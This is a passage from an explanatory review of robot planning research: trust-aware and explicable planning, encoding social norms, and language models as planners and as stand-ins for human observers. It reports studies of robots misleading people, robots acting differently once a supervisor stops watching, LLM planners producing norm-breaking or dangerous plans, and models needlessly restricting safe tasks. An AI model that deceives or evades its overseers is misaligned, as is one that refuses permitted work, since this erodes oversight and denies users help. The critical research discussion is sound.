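Seventy-nine people supervised a simulated office robot for ten rounds. In each round, they could watch the robot or label images for extra points. In the last round, trust averaged 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for one that chose at random between explicable and optimal plans, and 0.39 for one that always used optimal plans. A robot that was always explicable gained trust even faster, but the combined cost of its plans and the supervisor's time averaged 3,170, compared with 156 for the trust-aware robot.

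The size of that gap depends on the costs the researchers chose for actions such as clearing rubble. Some were as high as 245, compared with 1 for an ordinary action. The researchers also excluded anyone who had watched three rounds or fewer, which may have removed the most trusting participants.

### Misleading people

A robot that can shape people's beliefs can also mislead them. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to make them eat more healthily.

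Model reconciliation guards against false statements by allowing only changes to $M_R^H$ that make it agree with $M_R$. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, point out that without this rule a robot could sometimes give shorter explanations. In one of their scenarios, a rescuer takes a roundabout route because of several piles of rubble. The rescuer could list every pile, or could explain the route equally well by falsely claiming that a single door is blocked.

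They asked 147 people online whether such behaviour was acceptable. Respondents were divided over whether a rescuer could falsely report an area as searched to steer a teammate elsewhere. More people accepted the lie about the door, including about 60% of those who imagined telling it to a robot. Approval fell when the teammate would find out, although people remained fairly positive if that teammate was a robot. When the teammate being lied to was human, it made little difference whether the liar was a person or a robot. Two of the three groups imagined telling the lies themselves, so their approval is weak evidence of how people would feel about being lied to.

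A robot that is banned from making false statements can still mislead people through its behaviour. The taxi that matched people's initial expectation said nothing, but it left them believing that traffic was light. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that explicable behaviour can count as deception when it reinforces a false belief, but they say it may be just a white lie meant to make the interaction easier. This defence is reasonable if the belief is unimportant, but not if someone is relying on it to decide when to leave for the airport.

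They also suggest a stricter rule, under which the robot picks the plan closest to the observer's expectation from only those that are optimal in $M_R$. At worst, the robot then misleads by omission. The rule helps only if the robot has several optimal plans and one of them looks sensible. In the earlier driving experiment, the rule would have excluded the explicable plan in seven of the 13 test problems.

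Trust-aware planning can mislead a supervisor over a longer period. The supervisor stops watching because everything they saw made sense, and the robot then switches to plans that might have made them intervene. Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot's model is correct, so the robot still completes the task. For cases where the model might be wrong, they propose penalising unobserved failures so that the robot doesn't encourage complete trust. This makes failures less likely, but the supervisor still doesn't know that the robot behaves differently when nobody is watching. Their framework also lets the robot earn trust by explaining its efficient plans from the start, and then it wouldn't need to change its behaviour once the supervisor stopped watching.

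## Writing social norms into a robot's planner

Trust-aware planning lets a robot stop being explicable once its supervisor has stopped watching, because unobserved behaviour can't surprise anyone. But a social norm applies whether or not anyone is watching. If a hospital robot shouldn't take a short cut through the chapel, it shouldn't do so at three in the morning either, even if the night nurse has come to expect it and the clean sheets still get delivered.

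The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes norms as rules that people prefer to follow if they hold two kinds of expectation, according to *Norms in the Wild*, a review of her work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. An empirical expectation is a belief about what other people do. A normative expectation is a belief about what other people think one ought to do, sometimes together with a belief about how they will treat someone who doesn't. Visitors to a hospital ward may whisper because they hear others whispering and believe that those others would disapprove of shouting. If everybody else starts to shout, the visitors may stop whispering without changing their minds about what is right. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, people's behaviour matches their normative beliefs only if they also believe that others will conform.

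The human's model of the robot, $M_R^H$, represents only empirical expectations, so a planner that follows norms must also be given the rule. Engineers usually leave out Bicchieri's conditions for following a norm, so a robot with a rule to whisper will keep whispering even when everyone on the ward is shouting.

### Penalties and explicit rules

Social norms are informal rules (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2017, *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*), so there is usually no text for an engineer to copy. The simplest way to encode a norm is to penalize breaking it. *Explicit Representation of Social Norms for Social Robots* (Carlucci, Nardi and colleagues, 2015) describes how designers of the Human Aware Task Planner attach penalties to socially bad situations, which the planner uses to score possible plans and choose the best one. If interrupting a conversation carries a penalty of 20, the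 robot will avoid it by taking a detour with a penalty of 15, but not one with a penalty of 25.

The same method works for movement. In *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, Ikeda, Higger and colleagues programmed a four-legged robot to keep to the right of a hallway. Their program builds a path from small steps across a grid and penalizes each step according to its direction relative to the hallway. Steps toward the right side get smaller penalties, so the robot ends up walking there.

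Carlucci and colleagues object that designers write such penalties for one task and one building and have to rewrite them for the next. They propose a separate list of general rules. Each rule is a pair $(\varphi, a)$, meaning that the robot must perform the social action $a$ whenever the condition $\varphi$ holds. For instance, it must thank a person who has helped it and stop if the corridor is crowded. A second list connects these conditions to the current task.

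The example is a robot without arms that has to take printouts to a room behind a closed door. The basic plan has five steps: go to the printer, have someone load the paper, go to the door, have someone open it, and go through. The program then checks each step against the rules. The robot needs help to get the paper onto its tray, but nobody is near, so the program adds an action to approach someone. Somebody is near after that action, so the program adds a greeting, a "please" and a reason for the request. It adds thanks after the paper is loaded. The executable plan grows from 12 actions to 34.

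Carlucci and colleagues tried the robot on people walking through their department who knew nothing about the experiment. The robot completed its task with someone's help in 42% of 70 runs, and people didn't answer it at all in another 42%. The researchers say these figures don't show whether the norms were effective. They switched different norms on and off between runs but report only the combined result.

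The method adds courtesies to a plan already chosen. If that plan takes the robot through the middle of a conversation, the rules can make it stop and ask to pass, but they can't send it by another route. In *Too Cool for School*, by contrast, the planner takes the norm into account while it selects actions. Tomic and colleagues describe a hospital robot that has to call a boy named Tom to class. If his roommate is asleep, the program infers that the social context is "silent", which rules out speaking, so the planner has the robot beep and show a message on its screen. The researchers ran one trial in each context with a real robot. The experimenter typed in the sensor readings, so the trials didn't test whether a robot can tell that a child is asleep.

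### Roles and institutions

Many norms depend on a person's role. In football, for example, a goalkeeper may handle the ball but a striker may not. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) therefore groups norms into "institutions", which consist of roles, actions, objects with a function, and the norms that connect them. In the paper's trading institution, the buyer must pay, the seller must hand over the goods, and payment must come before the buyer receives the goods.

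None of this mentions a particular robot. A separate "grounding" specifies who and what fills each place: a small humanoid robot is the buyer, a woman called Sally is the seller, banknotes are the payment, and a battery is the goods. The program checks that everyone can do what their role requires. It then treats each norm $n$ as the set $[\![n]\!]$ of all courses of events that satisfy it. A course of events $\tau$ adheres to the institution if it belongs to every one of these sets:

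$$\tau \in \bigcap_{n \in \text{Norms}} [\![n]\!]$$

Tomic and colleagues compare two stories in which the robot hands Sally the banknotes. In the first, she gives the robot the battery, and in the second, she gives the banknotes back. The second story fails because the seller has to hand over goods, and banknotes don't count as goods in this grounding.

Tomic and colleagues also used the method for a children's game in which a catcher chases a runner between letters on the floor. Two robots played it first, and the researchers only had to change the grounding to let a child play the runner. Separating roles from players is useful because the same robot may chase a child as the catcher in a game but not as a porter in the same corridor. Deciding which institution applies is harder. A game at school is still subject to the school's rules, and the researchers leave how to combine overlapping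 institutions to future work.

### When norms conflict

Adherence in this sense requires every norm to hold, which is sometimes impossible. Suppose a hospital robot is carrying medicine down a corridor where people keep to the right. Two people are talking ahead of it, one against the right-hand wall and the other in the middle. Not walking between people in conversation is a familiar rule of robot navigation, which *Out of My Way* (2020) gives as an example, and Petrak, Sopper and colleagues (2021), in *Do you mind if I pass through?*, studied how a robot should behave in just this situation. The robot has three options, and each breaks one norm:

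| Option | Norm broken | Weight of the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Cut between the two people | Don't interrupt a conversation | 4 |
| Pass on the left | Keep to the right | 1 |
| Wait until they have finished | Deliver medicine on time | 10 |

A planner that minimises the total weight passes on the left, while one with strict rules finds no acceptable plan. If the robot then stands still, the medicine arrives late, which is the worst of the three outcomes by the designer's weights. A designer could avoid this by writing exceptions, such as "keep right unless people are blocking the way", but would have to foresee every conflict.

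Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) explain in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* why the problem remains when outcomes are uncertain. If the norms can't all be satisfied, a planner that maximizes the probability of satisfying all of them finds that this probability is zero for every policy, so it can't distinguish a minor violation from a serious one.

Their solution gives each norm a weight $w$ and a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. For example, $\mathbf{G}\,\textit{roomsClean}$ means that the rooms are clean at every moment. The program turns each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that keeps track of whether events so far fit the norm. At every time step, the robot can either keep a norm or suspend it. If the robot suspends the norm, the automaton ignores that step and the robot incurs a cost of $w$. The total cost of violations is

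$$\text{Viol} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} \sum_{i} w_i\, x_{i,t}$$

where $x_{i,t}$ is 1 if the robot suspends norm $i$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The robot chooses a policy that keeps the expected total as low as possible.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this on a simulated vacuum cleaner with four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't talk to people who are speaking (5), don't get damaged (200), and don't let people get injured (40,000). They set $\gamma$ to 0.99.

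| Situation | Robot's choice | Cost | Alternative | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but dries up in three steps | Wait | 2.97 | Vacuum it | 200 |
| Broken glass, and no way to warn the person | Vacuum it, despite the damage | 200 | Leave it for one step | 5,001 |
| Broken glass, and a person on the phone | Interrupt the call to warn them | 103.96 | Vacuum it | 200 |

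The 5,001 is 1 for the dirty room plus $40{,}000 \times 0.125$, where 0.125 is the probability that the person walks in during that step. In the last case, the robot needs one step to reach the person, who will still be on the phone with probability 0.8, so the cost of the interruption is $5 \times 0.99 \times 0.8 = 3.96$. The other 100 is the cost of leaving the glass on the floor forever, $1/(1-0.99)$.

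This last choice depends heavily on the discount factor. If $\gamma$ were 0.995, the total penalty for leaving the glass forever would be 200 instead of 100, and the robot would vacuum it up, even though nobody's opinion about glass, phone calls or damage had changed. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

Their method penalises a breach at every time step it lasts. Suppose that passing the two people on the left takes the medicine robot five steps, while cutting between them takes only one. The total penalty is now about 4.9 for passing on the left and 4 for cutting between them, so the robot interrupts the conversation. A designer who chose weights that would be right for a fixed penalty per breach would get the wrong behaviour.

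The method also slows down as the number of norms grows, because at each step the robot has to consider every combination of keeping and suspending them. Four norms give 16 combinations, and 20 give about a million.

### Learning norms from behaviour

Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that robots could learn norms from spoken instructions or by observing others, so designers would not have to write them all down. Robots already learn some conventions of movement. Robohub's *New robot rolls with the rules of pedestrian conduct* describes an MIT robot trained to move through busy hallways as pedestrians do. It travels at 1.2 m/s, a typical walking speed, and chooses a new velocity every tenth of a second instead of planning a whole route. Banisetty, Sebastian and Feil-Seifer, in *Socially-Aware Navigation*, studied whether a robot can use a model of the distances between people to infer what they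 are doing, so that it can choose suitable behaviour.

Observation reveals what people do, which is the basis of what Bicchieri calls empirical expectations, but not what they think others ought to do. A robot that learned from the people in a hospital corridor might learn to keep right, but it might just as easily learn to stop in a doorway, as people do when they check their phones. To tell the norm from the bad habit, it would need evidence of approval and disapproval, such as complaints or annoyed looks. If designers supply this evidence through a reward, they again have to decide how much each breach matters.

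### Evidence from corridors

Most of the evidence on how people react to such rules comes from robots moving through corridors. Francis and colleagues' 2025 guidelines, quoted by Ikeda and colleagues, list eight principles for this kind of movement, including safety, comfort, legibility and politeness. User studies have mostly examined more concrete behavior, such as how close the robot comes, how fast it moves and which side it passes on.

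Work on distance began with the zones that the anthropologist Edward Hall described in the 1960s. His intimate zone reaches 45 cm from the body, his personal zone 1.2 m, and his social zone 3.5 m. In *Evaluation of Passing Distance for Social Robots*, Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt (2006) had ten people walk past a robot that kept a sideways distance of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 m. On average, participants rated the largest distance most comfortable, at 4.25 out of 5. The researchers took this as evidence that people want robots to stay out of their intimate zone, but all three distances lie inside it. Keeping further away didn't suit everyone. The five participants with a technical background slightly preferred 0.3 m, and one person complained that the robot was paying him too much attention.

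Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, examined speed as well as distance. Thirty-two people each met a robot five times in a hallway, and the researchers analysed 158 of the encounters. Average comfort was 4.04 out of 5 when the robot moved at 1.4 m/s and 3.56 at 2.8 m/s. Comfort rose sharply once the closest distance exceeded about half a metre and then levelled off. Comfort correlated most strongly with time to collision, meaning how soon the robot and the person would have collided if neither had changed course.

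The effect of speed is less certain than it looks. Each person experienced only one speed, so the comparison is between two groups of 16. The gap between the groups' ratings also closed over the five encounters, and both averaged 3.81 in the last one. These trends were not statistically significant, but they would be consistent with people's surprise wearing off.

Jafari and colleagues combined all their measurements into a predictor of comfort that a path planner could use. They set its weights by looking at the plots and tested it on the same data. It classified 66% of the 145 encounters correctly. People were comfortable in 95 of them, so a program that always predicted comfort would have been right almost as often.

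Designers often check a robot's path from above, on a screen. In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used virtual reality to show 24 people the same paths from above and through the eyes of pedestrians. The robot passed 0.95 m from the nearest pedestrian. On a seven-point scale of how disturbing the robot was, ratings averaged 2.7 from that pedestrian's position and 2.3 from above. The difference is small but significant, so a path can look more acceptable to its designer than to the person it affects most. When the robot nodded to the nearest pedestrian, people found it more sociable (4.5 on average, instead of 3.5) but no less disturbing, so the nod apparently didn't make up for passing too close.

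Ikeda and colleagues made the clearest comparison between norms and other qualities. In an online study, they showed 166 people four videos of their robot meeting a person in a hallway. In one video, the robot kept right, walked at 0.5 m/s and pointed its arm where it was going. The other videos each changed one feature: the robot walked down the middle, walked at 1.3 m/s, or didn't point. People ranked the full combination best and the robot in the middle worst. They even felt less safe with the robot in the middle than with the fast one.

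Ikeda and colleagues conclude that social norms matter most. But the hallway was only 1.5 m wide, so a robot in the middle was also closer to the person and more in the way. Participants had also just watched a video of people walking on the right. A robot that kept to the left would have been a better test, because it would have broken the norm while leaving just as much room.

### Whose norms, and whether they apply to robots

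Choosing the weights is a moral decision as well as a technical one. In the vacuum cleaner's norms, damage to the robot counts 40 times as much as interrupting a phone call. The robot's owner might agree with that, but the person on the phone has no say. One reply is that the exact numbers often don't matter. The robot would still vacuum up the broken glass if the weight on human injury were 25 times smaller. Kasenberg and Scheutz mention an alternative, which is to rank the norms so that no number of minor breaches can outweigh a major one. A ranking is easier to agree on, but it would make the medicine robot pass on the wrong side in a hundred corridors to avoid interrupting a single conversation.

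Norms also vary between cultures and places. Pacchierotti and colleagues note that personal space differs considerably with cultural background, and people don't pass on the same side everywhere. Findings disagree even within one kind of setting. The robot used by Pacchierotti's group started to move aside 6 m from a person, because participants in an earlier pilot had liked that distance best. In a pilot for *Look Further* (2026), a study of delivery robots in residential buildings, ten participants found 6 m uncomfortably close and some found 10 m confusing, so the designers chose 8 m. The robots and buildings differed and both groups were small, so neither distance is a general rule.

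The methods of Carlucci and colleagues and of Tomic and colleagues keep the norms separate from the rest of the program, so a designer can replace "keep right" with "keep left" without changing the robot's other knowledge. Someone still has to find out what the local norms are, and people who share a building may have different ones.

A more basic doubt is whether people apply human norms to robots at all. Some evidence suggests that they do. In the study *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?* (2022), 23 people met a robot in a narrow corridor where it could turn its body and slide sideways, as people do to let each other through. Ikeda and colleagues report that participants preferred this human-like way of passing. But Jafari and colleagues point out that people want different distances from robots than from each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative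 Cognition* also describes norms as patterns of behaviour that social sanctions keep in place, and sanctions such as disapproving looks have no effect on a robot vacuum cleaner.

In Bicchieri's terms, the doubt is about normative expectations, which these studies hardly measured. Most measured whether people felt comfortable. Ikeda and colleagues included a questionnaire on social norms, but three of its five items were about whether the robot took a usual or typical path, which is an empirical matter. The other two were about whether it followed conventions and took social expectations into account. None was about whether the robot ought to have kept to the right.

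## Language models as planners and as stand-ins for the observer

Norms that a designer writes into a planner cover only the situations the designer thought of. Large language models might supply norms for the others. They learn by predicting text in a vast amount of human writing, which includes etiquette advice, complaints about neighbours and instructions for house guests. Such writing describes what people do and also what they think others ought to do, and a robot can't easily learn the latter by watching people in a corridor. A robot that plans with a language model might therefore whisper on a hospital ward even if nobody gave it a rule about whispering.

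A model may not act on a norm even if its training data describes it. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (September 2026) points out that developers train most robotics foundation models (large models that can serve many robots and tasks) to perform tasks well, not to behave in ways people easily understand.

### From a camera view to a plan

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how a multimodal language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, can plan for a robot. The model receives a picture from the robot's viewpoint and a copy with the objects numbered. It also receives a goal, such as going to a trash bin across the road, and a list of 18 permitted actions, including walking to an object, speaking to someone, knocking on a door and waiting.

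The model outputs a list of actions, such as walking to object 14 and picking it up. A simulator carries them out and produces a new picture. The model then ends the task or continues, for at most three rounds.

A classical planner uses explicit preconditions and action costs to search for the plan with the lowest total cost. A language model writes the plan directly, based on pictures, instructions and the patterns it learned in training. The designer then doesn't have to write out $M_R$ in full, but nothing guarantees that the plan will work.

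### Following norms that nobody stated

NormAct has 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In every scene, the robot can reach its goal by either following or breaking an unstated norm. In one task, it can get to a trash bin by using the crosswalk or by walking straight across the roadway. In other tasks, it has to collect a toy from a pickup point with a queue, ask for directions when some of the people nearby are already talking, or help a friend find a ball that is in someone else's bedroom.

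Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors. Each model planned for every scene three times: with no hint, with a broad reminder such as "Please follow traffic rules", and with the specific rule, such as using the crosswalk. The scores depended only on the robot's actions, so stated intentions to be polite did not count.

Without a hint, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of the 1,650 trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. In 779 trials, almost half, they reached the goal and broke the norm. The table shows how the hints changed these results. Its last two columns give the two kinds of failure that changed most, as shares of all trials.

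| Hint | Norm followed | Norm followed and goal reached | Failed to recognise the norm | Sacrificed the goal or the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% | 47.3% | 6.8% |
| Broad reminder | 43.9% | 34.5% | 32.8% | 18.0% |
| Actual rule | 63.8% | 50.6% | 12.5% | 21.9% |

Compliance varied widely between tasks. The models kept out of the private bedroom in 0.7% of trials without a hint and 71.3% when they had the rule. When another person was in the robot's way, the broad reminder alone raised compliance from 38% to 90%. But telling the models to use the crosswalk made almost no difference (37.3% without the rule and 38.7% with it), so ignorance of the rule can't have been the main difficulty in that task.

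Without hints, the robot scored zero on two tasks: returning a mop after cleaning the floor, and washing a bowl after eating the bread in it. The scoring is rather strict here, because people often leave a bowl for later without offending anyone. Leaving out both tasks raises average compliance without hints from 24.7% to about 30%, which is still low.

### Noticing a norm and knowing it

A planner may break a norm because it doesn't know it, or because it doesn't notice that the norm applies. To find out which kind of help matters more, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro three further kinds of hint:

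| Added to the goal | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Broad reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Hint written by a small vision model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Relevant facts about the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Actual rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Giving Gemini 3 Pro the relevant facts helped almost as much as giving it the rule. The hint for the road was only that there was a marked crossing between the robot and its destination, and the hint for the tap was that water was running. The model could usually work out the rest, so it must have already learned most of these norms. Its usual failure was not picking out the relevant detail from the picture.

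However, the hints improved the model's perception and also showed it what was relevant, because a person had chosen the one or two facts in view that mattered. In the bedroom task, the hint even included an instruction to consider whether to go in. A fairer test of perception would give the model a description of the whole scene, including the irrelevant parts.

The poor result for general norms is also hard to interpret, because a search program selected five entries from a database of about 150,000 situational norms and nobody checked whether they were relevant. A better search might have helped more.

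The small vision model, NormPredictor, took the picture and the goal as input and generated a hint for the planner. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes. Its training pictures came from a different source but covered the same eleven tasks, so we can't tell whether it would identify norms outside its training data. Correct hints often didn't lead to a plan that both followed the norm and reached the goal. In the bedroom task, 94% of the hints were correct, but Gemini 3 Pro did both in only 16% of scenes.

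This is partly because the models had trouble combining a norm with a goal. In the task about asking for directions, stating the rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7% but lowered joint success from 56.0% to 42.7%. A robot that asks nobody counts as compliant, so some of the models probably avoided interrupting people by giving up on directions. A symbolic planner with weighted norms would make such trade-offs using weights that a designer can inspect, which the language models lacked.

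The figures for the kinds of error are approximate, because GPT-4o-mini sorted the failures and a researcher who could see its answers agreed with 97 of the 120 they checked. The main scores are more reliable, but Zhao and colleagues ran each model only once per scene and hint, and the scenes were short and synthetic. They also warn that their norms aren't culturally universal. Their broad reminders were different for each task, so they didn't test a single general instruction, such as to be considerate of other people, that a manufacturer could give a robot for all its tasks.

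### Dangerous plans

A similar gap appears when the unstated requirement is to avoid harm. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) introduced DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 tasks written in a formal planning language. In one example, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can achieve the goal by leaving the knife on the table or putting it in a drawer, but only the drawer keeps it out of the child's reach.

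Every task has a hidden danger counter, $d$, which starts at zero. Certain actions raise it under certain conditions. For instance, putting the knife on the table raises it only if a child is near the table. For a plan $\pi$ with $n$ actions,

$$\pi \text{ is safe} \iff \pi \text{ is feasible and } d_n \le d_{\max}$$

where $d_n$ is the counter's final value. A feasible plan is one that the robot can carry out and that achieves the goal. The researchers set $d_{\max}$ to 0, so a single danger makes a plan unsafe. The language model can see that a child is near the table, but it has to infer that this makes the table a bad place for a knife.

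The researchers tested 23 models, running the commercial ones in November 2025. On 1,044 difficult tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a feasible plan only 0.4% of the time, but 28.3% of its plans were dangerous (28.7% in the results section, rather than the abstract). The share of feasible plans that were safe varied widely among other good planners, from 81.4% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort to 56.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking and 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary tasks, because the researchers chose tasks that a panel of seven models had found hard.

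A weak planner may look unsafe just because its plans don't work. The researchers therefore calculated "safety intention", the share of plans that would avoid danger if every action in them were possible. The overall safety rate was close to feasibility multiplied by safety intention. For example, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters had a feasibility of 52.5% and a safety intention of 52.0%, so its predicted safety rate was about 27%.

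Among the 18 open models, feasibility ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, but safety intention ranged only from 38% to 57%. The researchers conclude that larger models produce more safe plans mainly because more of their plans work. This is convincing for the larger models. For the smallest ones, the safety intention score may overstate awareness of danger, because a plan made of meaningless actions causes no danger and is therefore counted as avoiding it. If so, awareness of danger improves with size somewhat more than the scores show.

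DESPITE also includes normative dangers, such as invading someone's privacy. In one task, a delivery robot should wait for a church service to end but interrupts it. Tasks with normative dangers made up 18.4% of the tasks easiest to complete safely and 40.0% of the hardest, even though their plans were shorter on average. According to the researchers, this is because a burn or a spill changes something a sensor could detect, whereas a breach of privacy often doesn't.

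These tasks contain no pictures, so errors in visual perception can't explain why the models missed the dangers. The relevant fact is in the text, but only as one item in a list. Adding irrelevant actions to 50 tasks lowered safety intention by an average of 10.9 percentage points. GPT-5-mini kept making plans that worked but lost 22.9 points in safety. Together with the results from NormAct, this suggests that models often have the necessary facts and general knowledge but don't connect them unless someone points out which facts matter.

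### Newer models

Results from late 2026 are better in some respects, though the tests differ too much to compare directly. In *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026), models ran a simulated household robot through 750 short episodes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 83.5% of them, Claude Fable 5.2 in 82.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 80.3%, and GPT-4o, a much older model, in 24.3%.

One part of LUDIUS follows a family celebrating the Korean Lunar New Year, with customs such as serving elders before children. The three newer models succeeded in 82% to 87% of these episodes. The researchers also reversed some of the customs, for example so that children came first. Of 57 cases that models had passed under the original customs, they passed 56 under the reversed ones. The models were therefore following the rules they had been given rather than relying on what they had learned in training. This is useful for a robot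 that moves between households. But the models were told the rules, as in the last row of the NormAct tables, so the test doesn't show whether newer models notice unstated norms more often.

A robot that can't infer a norm from the scene might still learn it from the people around it. *NormGym* (November 2026) tested whether language-model agents can learn a community's unfamiliar norms by interacting with its members. The agents learned only from their own violations, not from seeing others follow or break the norms, and training hardly changed this. A household robot with the same weakness would have to break each new norm before learning it.

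The newest models now tend to be too cautious about danger. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed models computer-generated pictures of a robot at work and asked what the robot should do next. It could go ahead, go ahead with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In tasks with a sequence of pictures, it could also recover from a mistake or call a person. To get a full score, a model had to choose the right type of response, explain the risk correctly and give a workable next step.

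Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with full scores on 56.1% of single pictures and 61.5% of sequences. It never agreed to a harmful goal, but it needlessly restricted 49.2% of the safe tasks in single pictures and 42.1% in sequences. In sequences where GPT-6 Astra correctly recognized that precautions were necessary and why, it still failed to propose workable handling 27.1% of the time.

Excessive caution also makes a robot's behaviour less explicable, since a person who asks for a glass of water will be puzzled if the robot refuses. None of these benchmarks gives the planner a formal safety bound, so avoiding harm depends entirely on the model.

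### Asking a language model what a person would think

An explicable planner needs access to the observer's expectations, and Sreedharan and colleagues say the critical consideration is what form that access takes. Designers can write $M_R^H$ by hand or collect human labels, but both take time. It would be much quicker to describe the robot's plan to a language model, ask whether a person watching would find it explicable, and change the plan if the answer is no.

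To answer well, the model has to ignore information that the observer lacks. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this on autumn 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They wrote 20 situations, covering explicable, legible, predictable and deliberately ambiguous behaviour in five settings. In one, a robot takes a long route because of obstacles that the observer doesn't know about, and the model had to predict whether the observer would find the route explicable.

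They gave the same situations to 100 people, 20 for each setting. GPT-4's answers were close to people's, and most people agreed with its explanations. But small changes to the questions exposed weaknesses:

- **Unseen robot:** Verma and colleagues added that the observer could not see the robot, which made "can't say" the right answer. GPT-4 got only one of the 20 situations right.
- **Unreadable label:** In the legibility example, the robot had a label calling it "not a legible agent", but the observer couldn't read it. Irrelevant details of this kind lowered GPT-4's scores for all four types of behaviour.
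- **Repeated questions:** When the researchers asked the same question ten times, GPT-4 switched between yes and no. They had set the randomness of its answers to the maximum, however, which makes this a harsh test.

For comparison, 20 people watched a video of a real Fetch robot that picked up a block and stepped towards one of two goals. When the robot was blurred beyond recognition, 75% answered "can't say" and the rest answered "no". People did much better than GPT-4, but this was only one of the 20 situations. "No" is also defensible, since a robot doesn't reveal its goal if nobody can see it.

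These results don't settle what current models can do. LUDIUS includes episodes in which the robot must track what each resident has seen and been told. In one example, a resident has taken the afternoon off without telling their housemate, and asks the robot whether the housemate thinks they are at work. Across six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the average success rate on such episodes was 66.1%, with individual models ranging from 26.7% to 86.7%. The average for remembering people's preferences and routines was 87.4%. The best models are fairly good at reasoning about what people know, but this is harder for them than remembering facts. The examples mostly concern what residents believe about each other and the household, not whether they would find a robot's plan odd.

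### How well the stand-in matches people

Studies comparing models' judgements with people's have had mixed results. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) asked models to judge scenarios as outside observers. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correlations with people's judgements reached 0.82 to 0.83, but that the models were too positive and understood videos poorly.

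Lockwood and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate from transcripts how each of 25 older adults had rated a conversation with a robot. The models' estimates of enjoyment correlated with the real ratings at between 0.46 and 0.72. Their estimates of comfort correlated negatively, at between −0.44 and −0.67, so the people they judged most comfortable tended to be those who had found the conversation strangest.

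This would be a serious failure, because strangeness is close to what an explicable planner tries to avoid. But the same reversal appeared in every model and was perfect in a set of artificial conversations, which could also happen if the question was scored in the wrong direction. Separately, four members of the laboratory talked to a robot running Claude Sonnet 4.5. They rated the strangeness of the conversation at 3.5 out of 5 on average, while the robot's estimate was 1.25. This suggests the model underestimated strangeness, but a sample of four people is weak evidence.

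The models' ratings also varied less than people's. Suppose a language model supplies the distance term in the objective for explicable planning. In the darkened room, the robot used the switch when $\alpha$ was above 8. If the language model gives distances of 0.2 and 0.6 instead of 0 and 1, $\alpha$ has to be above 20. A designer can correct for this by comparing some of the model's ratings with people's. An error that makes both distances too low by the same amount doesn't change the required $\alpha$, because the difference between them stays the same. But if the model reverses the two distances, no positive $\alpha$ will make the robot use the switch.

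Reading people's behaviour from a camera is harder than reading a transcript. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a system that interprets how people approach and look at a robot. An expert judged its descriptions correct in 65 of 108 clips that depended on gaze, though the actions it chose were right more often. Weiner and Korpan (2026), in *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, tested Gemini Robotics-ER, a model specialised for robots, on recordings of real interactions. It was better than the general-purpose GPT-4o-mini at spotting a robot's errors but worse at detailed social judgements. They warn that if several robots share one model, a mistake in social perception can affect all of them. A single robot that uses one model both to write and to judge its plans faces the same risk, since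 the model may well overlook the same norm both times.

Language models can also generate robot behaviour that people find unacceptable. In *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction* (2025), a language model generated touches to express emotions between people and robots. Participants found many of them too intimate or unnatural. They judged 65.1% appropriate when a person touched the robot, but only 47.5% when the robot touched a person.

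Psychologists and other social scientists have been testing language models as substitutes for human participants more generally. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews this work and notes that agreement between models and people varies widely from one survey question to another. A model that matches people's judgements of one kind of robot behaviour may therefore not match their judgements of another.

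Most of these comparisons also concern groups, while $M_R^H$ belongs to one person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that giving a model a richer description of a person doesn't make it faithful to that individual. In the darkened room, a model that gives the average person's answer would predict that the owner expects the robot to use the switch. But the owner watched the wheel break yesterday and expects something else. The language model can't take that into account without information about what the owner saw.

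## When the expected behaviour is dangerous

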